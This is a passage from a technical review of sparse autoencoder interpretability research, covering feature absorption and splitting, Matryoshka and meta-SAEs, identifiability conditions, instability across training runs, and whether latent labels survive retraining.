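Meta-SAEs test whether an SAE's latents are atomic. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 latents on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary, using an average of four meta-latents for each vector. The decoder vector for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian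 cities.

To test whether these parts made sense, a language model read descriptions of a latent's parts and tried to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% by guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong candidates were random latents. A stronger result is that the meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of similar width. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with those of the ordinary latents made the decomposition only slightly worse. Many latents in the large dictionary are therefore roughly combinations of latents in a small one.

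Training for sparsity can favor such combinations even without a hierarchy. To describe three colors and three shapes, a small dictionary needs six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so only one has to fire.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors. The other 45% could include whatever is particular to Einstein. The test also covers only the directions in the dictionary, so it does not establish whether GPT-2 itself processes Einstein as a unit or as a collection of parts. It does show that a separate entry in a large dictionary is not evidence that a concept is elementary.

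### Nested dictionaries

The main attempt to keep general and specific latents side by side is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues train one dictionary so that its first few thousand latents also work as a complete small dictionary, its first several thousand as a larger one, and so on. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all of these:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\lVert x-b_{\text{dec}}-\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert_2^2$$

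The loss also includes a term that revives dead latents. In the main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the widths in $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

This removes the incentive for absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is not. If the "starts with S" latent did not fire on "short", the smallest dictionary could not reconstruct the S direction, and its error would rise. The "starts with S" latent therefore has to keep firing, and the "short" latent represents only the rest of the word's activation. A latent's index is also somewhat informative, unlike in an ordinary SAE, because general latents tend to come first.

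With 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active per token, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | – | about 50% longer |

In a separate comparison of slightly narrower dictionaries, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance of the Matryoshka decoder vectors and 55% for BatchTopK. So the training method, as well as the model, affects how far latents break down into parts. Matryoshka dictionaries also isolated single concepts better, and their scores on most tests held steady or improved as they grew from 4K to 65K latents, while other types often got worse.

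The researcher still has to choose the nested widths. With three levels instead of five, the dictionary behaved more like an ordinary one. With ten, absorption fell slightly further, but reconstruction and label scores got worse. The levels of generality in a Matryoshka dictionary therefore depend partly on these choices. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accepts that nested training greatly reduces absorption and splitting but argues that it does not fix some of the faults of SAEs.

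### Merged features in narrow or overly sparse dictionaries

Nested training can worsen hedging, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes as the merging of correlated features in a dictionary too narrow to represent them separately. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and grows as the dictionary gets narrower, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and grows with width.

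To see why, suppose an SAE has only one latent for the two directions from the earlier example, and one S word in five is "short". If the latent's direction is exactly $s$, it reconstructs the ordinary S words perfectly and leaves a squared error of 1 on "short", so the average error is 0.20. Tilting the direction to $s+0.24\,t$ adds a small error to every ordinary S word but reduces the average to 0.15. In an experiment with these proportions, the single latent settled on a mixture of about four parts $s$ to one part $t$, so it represented neither feature exactly.

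Hedging in language models can be measured by adding 64 latents to a finished dictionary, continuing training, and checking whether the old decoder vectors move along the new ones. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. For Gemma 2 2B, this effect was strong in dictionaries with up to about 4,000 latents and much weaker in wider ones, though still present at 65,536. The innermost levels of a Matryoshka dictionary are in effect very narrow SAEs, so they hedge more. Weighting the levels differently in the loss improves the balance between hedging and absorption but does not eliminate either.

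An SAE also merges features when too few latents can be active at once, even if the dictionary has enough latents for all of them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial activations from 50 features, 11 of which were active on average. An SAE that could use 11 latents at a time learned the features exactly. An SAE limited to five latents at a time learned mixtures of features, with a mean squared error of 2.73. A dictionary with the 50 correct directions and the same limit had a higher error of 4.88, so training to reduce error favored the mixtures.

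Mixtures form between features that often occur together and also between features that rarely do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature. Allowing too many active latents did less damage than allowing too few, as in Song and colleagues' experiments on artificial data.

Nobody knows the correct number of active latents for a language model, so "Sparse but Wrong" proposes an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder vectors in one dictionary. Latents that contain pieces of the same features have more similar vectors. On artificial data, the average was lowest at the correct number of active latents. On Gemma 2 2B, single latents were best at identifying known concepts at the number this method picked. The paper concludes that most SAEs in common use are too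 sparse. This makes it harder to choose sparsity by agreement between seeds. TopK runs agree more when fewer latents are active, but some of the shared latents may be mixtures of features.

### Whether lost features return

Sparsity may also explain much of the splitting. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* assumes that a model's activations are built from a fixed list of features, and derives that SAEs with suitable sparsity recover the most common features first and rarer ones as the SAEs grow. A general feature may disappear at a medium width, where the SAE has room only for combined latents such as "starts with S and is short", but it should return alongside the specific features at a sufficiently large width.

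The paper tests this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match above 0.7 in every larger dictionary. A general feature also came back. The table shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" fired on inputs with four different beginnings:

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
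|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The smaller dictionaries in this experiment were also allowed fewer active latents, 32 at the narrowest widths compared with 128 at the widest. When the researchers allowed all widths 128, the dip disappeared. In this case, a tight limit on active latents had caused the splitting, and undoing it did not require extra width.

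By the same theory, the latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio would have similar decoder vectors because each includes the general San Francisco direction. A weaker sparsity penalty should separate out that direction, but only Anthropic could test this, by retraining its dictionaries.

These results are the best evidence that splitting is avoidable, but they may not apply to the activations inside language models, a question the paper leaves to future work. In Gemma Scope, absorption was worse at 65K latents than at 16K, and no sparsity setting removed it. Those dictionaries may be too narrow or too sparse for the general features to return.

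### Two widths in one catalogue

Catalogues such as Gemma Scope publish dictionaries of several widths for the same layer, but the widest does not contain every latent in the narrower ones. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary have a match in every larger dictionary, while the other 30% lack a match in at least one. Most latents in the widest dictionary have no match in the 4,096-latent one, because one-to-one matching can pair at most 4,096 of its 131,072 latents, or 3%.

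A larger dictionary describes the same text in finer detail. Bussmann and Leask's 768-latent dictionary for GPT-2 has one latent for weekdays, while their 49,152-latent dictionary has separate latents for individual days and a few that respond to several days. A finding about the weekday latent, such as how removing it changes the model's predictions, may not hold for the Monday latent. Claims that a feature is absent depend even more on dictionary size. For example, the 1,536-latent dictionary has a latent for "make sure", but the 768-latent dictionary has nothing close.

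One possible solution is to combine dictionaries of different widths. Bussmann and Leask built Frankenstein's SAE by starting with the smallest dictionary and adding only the novel latents from each larger one. With 40,214 latents, it reconstructed activations better than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. But it used many more latents per token, which by itself improves reconstruction. They also had to retrain the decoder, after which some latents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.73 to their originals, so the combined dictionary would need its own addresses.

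Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary widths and use the one that suits the task. In their tests, the width at which a single latent best identified a concept varied from one dataset to the next. Enlarging an existing dictionary may also change what its old entries mean. In Chanin and colleagues' hedging experiment, adding only 64 latents and continuing the training shifted the decoder vectors of the existing latents.

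## Why different dictionaries can fit the same activations

An SAE has far more latents than an activation vector has entries, so its decoder vectors cannot all be linearly independent. Different sets of latents can therefore sum to the same activation, and two dictionaries with few latents in common can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Requiring sparse sums removes much, but not all, of this freedom. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that even with noise-free data, researchers can identify the original dictionary only under strong assumptions.

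### When a sparse sum is unique

Suppose three latents in a plane have the decoder vectors $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,\,0.8)$. The activation vector $(1.6,\,0.8)$ equals both $d_1+d_3$ and $1.6\,d_1+0.8\,d_2$. Both sums are exact and use two latents, so a TopK SAE's reconstruction loss is the same for either one. An L1 penalty would be lower for the first, whose latent values add up to 2 instead of 2.4. If only one latent could be active at a time, no activation could be written in two ways, because no two of these vectors are parallel.

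The spark of a dictionary $D$ is the size of the smallest set of its decoder vectors in which one is a combination of the others. In the example it is 3. Sums of at most $k$ latents are unique if

$$\operatorname{spark}(D) > 2k .$$

This is equivalent to saying that for any two lists of latent values $f$ and $f'$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries each,

$$Df = Df' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' .$$

The condition uses $2k$ because the difference $f-f'$ can have up to $2k$ nonzero entries. If $f$ and $f'$ differ but give the same sum, then $D(f-f')=0$, so some set of at most $2k$ decoder vectors is linearly dependent. The three vectors above meet the condition for $k=1$, since 3 is more than $2k=2$, but not for $k=2$, where $2k=4$.

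In a space of $n$ dimensions, any $n+1$ vectors are linearly dependent, so $k$ can be at most half of $n$. A typical SAE for GPT-2 has 64 active latents in 768 dimensions, well below that limit. But one small group of dependent latents can break the condition. A dictionary with one latent for "starts with S", one for the word "short" and one for their sum has a spark of at most 3, so it fails the condition for every $k$ above 1.

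Learned vectors are seldom exactly dependent, but near dependence causes similar trouble once some reconstruction error is acceptable. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore use a stricter condition, the restricted isometry property:

$$(1-\delta)\,\lVert f\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Df\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\lVert f\rVert^2$$

When $\delta$ is small, every sparse list of values produces a vector with nearly the same norm as the list, so no combination of active latents comes close to cancelling out. Checking every combination is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for latents active in one or both of two observed activations. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, any encoder has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs, so two models can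 share a dictionary and still disagree about which latents are active.

### The Hillar–Sommer theorem and its assumptions

The spark condition concerns a dictionary that is already known. An SAE also has to learn the dictionary, and the relevant result comes from Hillar and Sommer's *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). In the version that Song and colleagues apply to TopK SAEs, there is a set of

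$$k\binom{M}{k}^{2}$$

sparse lists of latent values, where $M$ is the number of latents, with the following property. If two dictionaries both meet the spark condition and both reproduce the resulting activations exactly with at most $k$ active latents, they are the same dictionary up to the order and scaling of the decoder vectors.

TopK SAEs meet the sparsity requirement by design. Song and colleagues show that the spark condition follows if the encoder can recover any sparse list from its sum. If two different lists had the same sum, the encoder would receive the same input for both and could return only one of them. Researchers can measure approximately how well an encoder recovers sparse lists.

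In practice, SAEs don't meet the requirement of near-zero error. Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 SAEs left about 11% of the variance unexplained.

Nobody can check whether the data are varied enough, because the requirement concerns the unknown features behind the activations. The theorem's guarantee also requires about 10<sup>133</sup> examples for 16,384 latents with 20 active, the setting that gave the best agreement on Pythia 160M. Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples than the theorem requires can evidently be enough. For the earlier artificial test, with three of the 16 features active, the formula gives 940,800 examples, but TopK recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000.

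Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relax the assumptions. They prove that some or all of the original vectors can be recovered from noisy data even if the spark condition fails or the assumed dictionary is too large. Their proofs also require far fewer combinations of active features. But these results concern the dictionaries that give the sparsest descriptions, and SAE training may not find one.

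Real training runs produce different dictionaries, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail on language models. Song and colleagues therefore treat a high PW-MCC between runs as evidence of approximate consistency rather than a guarantee. Their argument also applies only to TopK SAEs, because other SAEs have no fixed number of active latents.

### Too many latents for some concepts, too few for others

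The theorem compares dictionaries of the same size, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. In Song and colleagues' artificial test described earlier, which used 160 latents for 80 true features, the dictionaries recovered the true features well (0.95) but agreed less with each other across runs (0.77). The spare latents lowered agreement because each run had a different set of near-duplicates. They did not lower the recovery score, which counts only the best 80 matches.

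With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. At least 720 features had no latent of their own, and the runs differed in which features they left out or merged. The recovery score is weak evidence that the latents found individual features. In a nearly identical experiment, which scored 0.74 for recovery and 0.62 for agreement, the activation vectors had only 20 entries. With so few dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 800 others has an average cosine of about 0.68, ignoring signs.

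A dictionary can have too many latents for common concepts and too few for rare ones. Song and colleagues divide the number of latents for a group of related features by the number of features in the group. If this ratio is above 1, different runs can learn different near-duplicates. If it is around 1, runs should learn the same latents. If it is below 1, some features have to share a latent or have none, and which features these are varies between runs.

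Common groups get more than their share of latents, as described earlier, but the experiment with ten groups of 80 features doesn't show all three conditions at once. By the fitted formula, the most common group got about 36 of the 80 latents and the rarest got one or two, so every group had fewer latents than features. A larger simulation had 50,000 groups of about eight features and 1,000 latents, which is enough for a common group to have more latents than features. Similarity between runs rose clearly with frequency. The trend was weak with only 80 latents and strong over a wide range of frequencies with 10,000.

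Wider dictionaries are more stable in some layers of real models and less stable in others. This may be partly because additional latents give some rare features a latent of their own but also create more duplicates of common features, and the balance between these two effects may differ by layer.

### The same region with different axes

Gerasimov and colleagues propose another source of disagreement, in which runs find the same region of activation space but describe it with different latents. The simplest case is a flat sheet. One run might learn the directions north and east, and another northeast and northwest. Either pair of axes gives the position of every point on the sheet, so both reconstruct it perfectly, although no axis belongs to both pairs. (Latents cannot be negative, so a real SAE needs at least three to cover a whole sheet, but it has the same freedom.)

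Sparsity can favor one dictionary over the other. If most activations lay exactly along north or east, the first run would need one latent for each of them where the second needs two. If the activations are spread evenly over the plane, neither pair of latents is better. The spark condition doesn't help either, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

In the two-dimensional example, each axis still has a cosine of 0.71 with its nearest counterpart, just enough to count as a match. In a region with hundreds of dimensions, two equally good sets of axes can be much further apart.

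To look for such regions in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the decoder vectors, which is roughly the number of dimensions they use substantially. In equally large sets of latents from 96 runs, unstable latents had an effective rank of 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The region also recurred across runs. The main directions of one run's unstable latents accounted for another run's unstable latents almost as well as for its own. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable latents by their decoder vectors in one run worked nearly as well on another.

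These are averages over a large region. An effective rank of 59% is about 450 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would contain 59% of an average vector's squared length. The overlap between runs is therefore less striking than it would be for a plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial 32-dimensional activations, each the sum of eight features. Of the 100 true features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds learned the 80 general features almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about 25% of runs. These latents occupied more similar regions across runs than chance would predict. But different choices of axes probably don't explain the whole effect. Four evenly spaced latents in a plane would give every direction in it a cosine similarity above 0.7 with at least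 one of them, so many of the learned latents probably pointed partly out of the plane.

The 20 features were still present in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired, and subtracted the rest of the SAE's reconstruction. What remained should be close to one of the true features. They clustered these remainders, and the cluster centers resembled the true features much more closely than the SAE's own latents had. The procedure required knowing that there were 20 features, and putting the corrected vectors back into the SAE did not improve its reconstructions.

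Gerasimov and colleagues present the result as evidence for one mechanism. They do not claim that it causes all the instability in language models.

### Concepts that form curves

Sometimes there may be no correct axes to find. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts in language models form manifolds, meaning curved shapes with few dimensions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as the temperature in "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and recorded the activations at layer 19. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the activations varied most. The activations for days of the week formed a circle, those for years a helix, and those for colors a bowl-like surface.

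To test whether the model uses these shapes, Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next. The model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly as the activation moved. For temperature, the researchers tracked words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot".

An SAE could represent a circle compactly with a few latents that together span its plane. Bhalla and colleagues studied SAEs of five types, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and found that the reconstruction of a shape kept improving as latents were added well beyond the minimum number. Most latents covered only part of a shape, and their ranges overlapped. In the case of calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others indicated the decade.

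A continuous curve has no natural places to divide it, so one run could learn a latent for temperatures from 30 to 50 degrees and another a latent for 40 to 60, with equally good reconstructions. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why dictionaries change between runs. As evidence, they compared different SAEs using optimal transport and found weak agreement between decoder vectors and between activations on random text, but strong agreement between activations on inputs for a single concept.

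That comparison mixed different types of SAE, so it is not a direct test of the seed's effect. The strong agreement is also partly expected because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, any SAE with good reconstructions must preserve the shape of the activations.

According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features into a small space. A circular plot of the weekdays therefore does not rule out seven separate features.

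### Whether true features exist

Some researchers conclude from the disagreement between dictionaries that the model has a definite list of features, which current training only partly recovers. Others conclude that no single list exists and that a dictionary is one useful description among many.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* makes the most detailed case for a definite list of features. It assumes that the list is fixed, that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from it, and that these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. It then proves that no other well-behaved dictionary can describe all activations exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total must use at least twice as many at once for some inputs.

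The paper illustrates this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes a second word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient once each appears without the other often enough.

The theorem assumes that such features exist. The evidence that they do comes from the theory's predictions, including that many latents persist as dictionaries grow. It also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both texts. Across pairs of SAEs trained on five different datasets, 26–59% of features matched. For directions found by PCA, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. This is good evidence that sparse dictionaries pick up something that does not depend on the training text, but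 the tests used embedding models rather than activations inside a language model.

Paulo and Belrose regard SAE features as a pragmatic decomposition. Song and colleagues reply that such a decomposition is more useful to science if it is reproducible, and that their TopK results show high consistency is possible. But consistency does not establish that the model has one true list of features, because SAEs can also agree when they share the same bias. For example, too tight a limit on active latents makes them learn the same mixtures. Nelson and colleagues similarly argue that agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient for all of them to have found the true features.

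The two views can also both be right about different parts of a model. Features that many runs recover may be definite directions, while temperature may be a curve that an SAE has to divide somehow. A list of the model's parts could still exist, but some entries would be regions or shapes instead of directions.

Researchers could help decide between the views by training many SAEs on only the part of the activations that lies in an unstable region, varying the width, the sparsity and the amount of data together. If the runs converged on the same directions, that would mean current training had missed features that were there. If they kept producing different directions with equally good reconstruction and sparsity, the region would have no preferred list of features. The GPT-2 runs in which the unstable share levelled off are not enough to decide this, because they varied only the amount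 of training data.

A second test is to examine the shape formed by the remainders, which Gerasimov and colleagues clustered in their artificial example. If a region of a language model contains separate features, the remainders should form tight clusters at the same places in every run. If the concept is continuous, they should spread out along a curve or surface. In either case, researchers would still need to check that the model uses what the clusters or curves represent, for example by steering along them and measuring the effect on its output.

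## What happens to labels when a dictionary is replaced

A label describes one latent of one trained SAE, so a retrained dictionary starts without labels. A language model can easily write new ones, but researchers can't tell from the new labels alone which new latent, if any, corresponds to an old one they have already tested or cited. To find out, they have to match the two dictionaries and then check whether the old label describes the matched latent.

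### One label through a retraining

Paulo and Belrose list the indices and labels of a few matched latents from two of their Pythia 160M runs. In the first run, latent 1817 fires on adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes". Its match in the second run is latent 66, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. The label for latent 66 also describes adverbs of frequency, so the old label would fit. Latent 1817 in the second run is almost certainly unrelated, because the numbering is arbitrary.

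Latent 12314 in the first run has the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations". This is a good label, since a language model that read it could tell texts on which the latent fires from other texts with 86.5% accuracy. One-to-one matching pairs the latent with latent 6024 of the second run, but only because every latent must have a partner. Their cosine similarity is 0.10, and latent 6024 seems to respond to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. The old label does not belong in the second dictionary, and copying it to latent 6024 would create a false entry.

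The usual threshold of 0.7 gives the right answer in both cases. It also accepts a pair with a cosine of 0.75 whose labels are both about percent signs.

### How many labels find a match

The GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues give a rough idea of how many labels a catalogue could keep. Their dictionaries had 16,384 latents, and the mean reappearance rate was 0.75.

| Latents in the old dictionary | Share | Number |
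|---|---|---|
| Expected to find a match in one new run | 75% | about 12,300 |
| Stable (match in at least 95% of runs) | 52.2% | about 8,550 |
| Unstable (match in at most 5% of runs) | 9.8% | about 1,600 |
| In between | 38.0% | about 6,230 |

About 4,100 labels would therefore have no match in a new run, and most of these would come from outside the unstable group. If the stable latents account for 8,200 to 8,550 of the expected matches and the unstable ones for hardly any, the latents in between account for about 3,700 to 4,100. Their average chance of a match is 59–66%, so more than 2,000 of them would lose their labels in any one retraining, and a different 2,000 or so would lose theirs in the next.

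If the catalogue's maintainers retrained twice and compared each new dictionary with the original, they could expect 10,500 to 12,300 of the original latents to have a match in both. Matching the third dictionary to the second instead would be less reliable, because a chain of two matches can link an original latent to an unrelated one.

A wider dictionary can lose far more labels. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, two training runs shared 30% of their features. At that rate, about 39,000 labels would carry over and about 92,000 would have no matching feature in the new dictionary.

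These calculations are illustrations, and the two percentages come from different metrics. The GPT-2 figure is based on the looser matching rule, which ignores the encoder vectors. The models and the places where the SAEs read activations also differ, so the drop from 75% to 30% does not measure the effect of width. Both calculations assume that only the seed changes. A team that updates its catalogue will often also change the training text, the sparsity or the type of SAE, and may well keep fewer labels.

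### Whether the old label fits the match

Song and colleagues tested whether matched latents get similar labels. They paired the latents of two TopK dictionaries for Pythia 160M. A language model labeled each latent separately, and a language model then rated how similar the two labels in each pair were, from 1 to 10.

| Cosine similarity of the pair | Mean similarity of the labels | Share of all pairs |
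|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 1.7 | 0.2% |
| 0.11–0.20 | 2.2 | 1.9% |
| 0.20–0.34 | 3.3 | 6.0% |
| 0.34–0.58 | 4.1 | 8.7% |
| 0.58–1.00 | 8.3 | 83.3% |

Latents with similar decoder vectors clearly tend to get similar labels. The ratings are less useful for choosing a threshold, because each mean comes from only 20 sampled pairs and the last row combines near-identical latents with pairs that would fail the usual threshold of 0.7. Some of the remaining difference between labels may come from the labelling rather than the retraining, since Neuronpedia's three labels for a single silicon latent also differ.

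Two similar labels can still share the same mistake. A more direct test would be to apply the old label to the new latent, and measure how well it predicts where that latent fires. Such a test needs care, because label scores are unreliable for individual latents. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored labels for about 250 latents in each of two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means that the change made no difference, and they call anything below 0.5 poor. For detection, the most dependable of their four tests, the results were:

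| What changed | Pythia 160M | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The body of text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The random draw of example texts | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

When another sample was drawn from the same body of text, the ten latents with the highest detection scores were hardly more likely than chance to be the same ones. The labels stayed similar in meaning even when the scores changed. So a label that scores 0.90 on the old latent and 0.75 on the new one may fit both equally well. A sounder check would compare the old label with labels from unrelated latents on the same excerpts. Chen used shuffled labels this way to test whether a scoring model was using the labels at all. On random excerpts of ordinary text, the correlation between the model's predictions and the latents' actual values was 0.33 with the right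 labels and 0.01 with the wrong ones.

A label may not carry over from an old latent to its match in the new dictionary, even if removing either one changes the network's output in nearly the same way. Li tried to check this for such pairs in image models, but could label too few latents from the available object annotations to get an answer.

### Good labels on latents that do not return

The Supreme Court latent is one of three in Paulo and Belrose's table with high-scoring labels but no counterpart in the other run. Their labels score between 0.85 and 0.91, while three quarters of all labels in these dictionaries score below about 0.8. Paulo and Belrose picked these examples to show the contrast, so the examples are not typical. Over the whole dictionary, latents that appeared in more runs had higher-scoring labels on average, but a significant fraction of those that appeared in only one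 run also had high scores.

Unstable latents with high-scoring labels appear to be common in GPT-2, based on counts from Gerasimov and colleagues. About 64% of unstable latents (1,020 of roughly 1,600) had a label with a detection score above 0.7, compared with about 77% of stable latents. This threshold is easy to pass, because a scorer that always answered "yes" would normally exceed it on this test set. Perfect scores separate the groups better, since the share of latents with a perfect score was 4.5 times as high in the stable group.

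The two groups' labels also use different words. These are the shares of labels containing each word, counting only labels that scored above 0.7:

| Word in the label | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| construction | 0.8% | 6.0% |

Labels for unstable latents mostly describe how a word is spelled, while labels for stable ones more often describe how words are used together. A language model can learn this difference from examples. Gerasimov and colleagues showed GPT-5 a set of 50 labels from each group, without saying what distinguished the groups, and it then sorted 88 of 100 new labels correctly.

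A maintainer could use the text of a label, without a second training run, to decide which latents to check first, but not which to delete. The test set contained equal numbers of stable and unstable latents, while in the dictionary stable latents outnumber unstable ones by more than five to one. If GPT-5 were right 88% of the time for both groups, it would correctly flag about 1,400 unstable latents and wrongly flag about 1,000 stable ones. Single words are even weaker evidence. Among the labels in the table, about 400 for unstable latents contain "substring", compared with about 740 for stable latents.

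### What a good score leaves open

A label score measures how well a description predicts when one latent in one SAE fires, without reference to any other dictionary. If two runs divide a continuous quantity such as temperature at different points, the latents in both can have accurate labels and perfect scores, even though neither run contains the other's latents. A high score is evidence that a latent has a describable pattern, but showing that retraining would find the same pattern requires other evidence.

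Latents can get labels that score well even when the language model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 latents per SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write the labels, and scored them by fuzzing. In many settings, the random copies scored close to the trained models, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation, and the scores fell almost to chance.

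A random network still passes on information about which word it received, and an SAE can turn that into latents for particular words, which are easy to label. Heap and colleagues found that latents from the random copies tended to fire on fewer different tokens than those from the trained models. Latents also became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not in the random copies. Average label scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing label scores with those for a random model, though they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

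Agreement between seeds distinguished the trained GPT-2 from its random control much better than label scores did.

Test design can raise scores further. Besides the middle-token shortcut in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing data, Chen found in October 2026 that just counting the marked tokens, without using the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969.

For anyone choosing latents from a catalogue, it matters more whether such shortcuts change which latents appear to have the best labels. Chen tested this with Jev, a commercial model that predicted how strongly each of 49 latents would fire on each token. The predictions had an average correlation with the actual values of 0.48 on Neuronpedia's stored excerpts and 0.33 on excerpts cut at random from ordinary text. The stored excerpts were also shorter and included fewer texts on which the latent did not fire, so the middle-token pattern may not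 explain the whole drop. The latents ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This suggests that the scores on stored excerpts are too high but the order is roughly right. Van der Ben and colleagues, using other scorers and other SAEs, found rankings much less reliable, so it is still unclear how far to trust the order.

### Labels that are broader than their latents

Label tests rarely catch errors caused by absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. The label "starts with S" would pass a model's check against the top examples of the Gemma 2 2B latent, even though the latent doesn't fire on "short". The usual tests take their positive examples from texts on which the latent fired, so those examples can't reveal a word it misses. The negative examples are often random texts, and only a few of them will happen to include such a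 word.

To find the exceptions, researchers have to start from the concept and collect text that should activate the latent. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether a latent fires on all the text about its concept than whether it fires only on that text, because an unbiased sample of text about a concept is hard to produce. As a basic check on their Golden Gate Bridge latent, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, and the latent fired strongly on all of them.

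Labels can also be too broad because the labelling model missed a detail. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt". Sentences about trousers would fit the label without activating the unit. The label still did well on two of the paper's other measures, which use natural text, because the strongest examples do contain the word. *FADE* therefore scores labels in four ways, including whether new text written from the label activates the unit and whether anything unrelated does. For neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, labels with high simulation scores often did badly on the test for unrelated activations.

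*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on labels from Neuronpedia. For 300 latents at each of six layers in three models, a language model wrote ten sentences from the label alone. A sentence succeeded if it activated the latent at more than half of its highest recorded value. With the site's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, 16–38% of the sentences succeeded, depending on the layer. With labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, 19–56% did.

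That is a strict standard, since a latent may fire only weakly on a sentence that fits its label. He and colleagues also used an easier test. A label passed if the latent activated more, on average, on five sentences that fit the label than on five that didn't. The default labels passed for only 38–70% of latents. In one failure, the label described web development in general, but the latent responded to code in the programming language Dart.

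### Searching a database by label

Neuronpedia's search compares the meaning of a query with the meaning of its labels. Direct measurements of how often such a search returns the right latents are hard to find, but the results on label quality suggest several ways it can fail.

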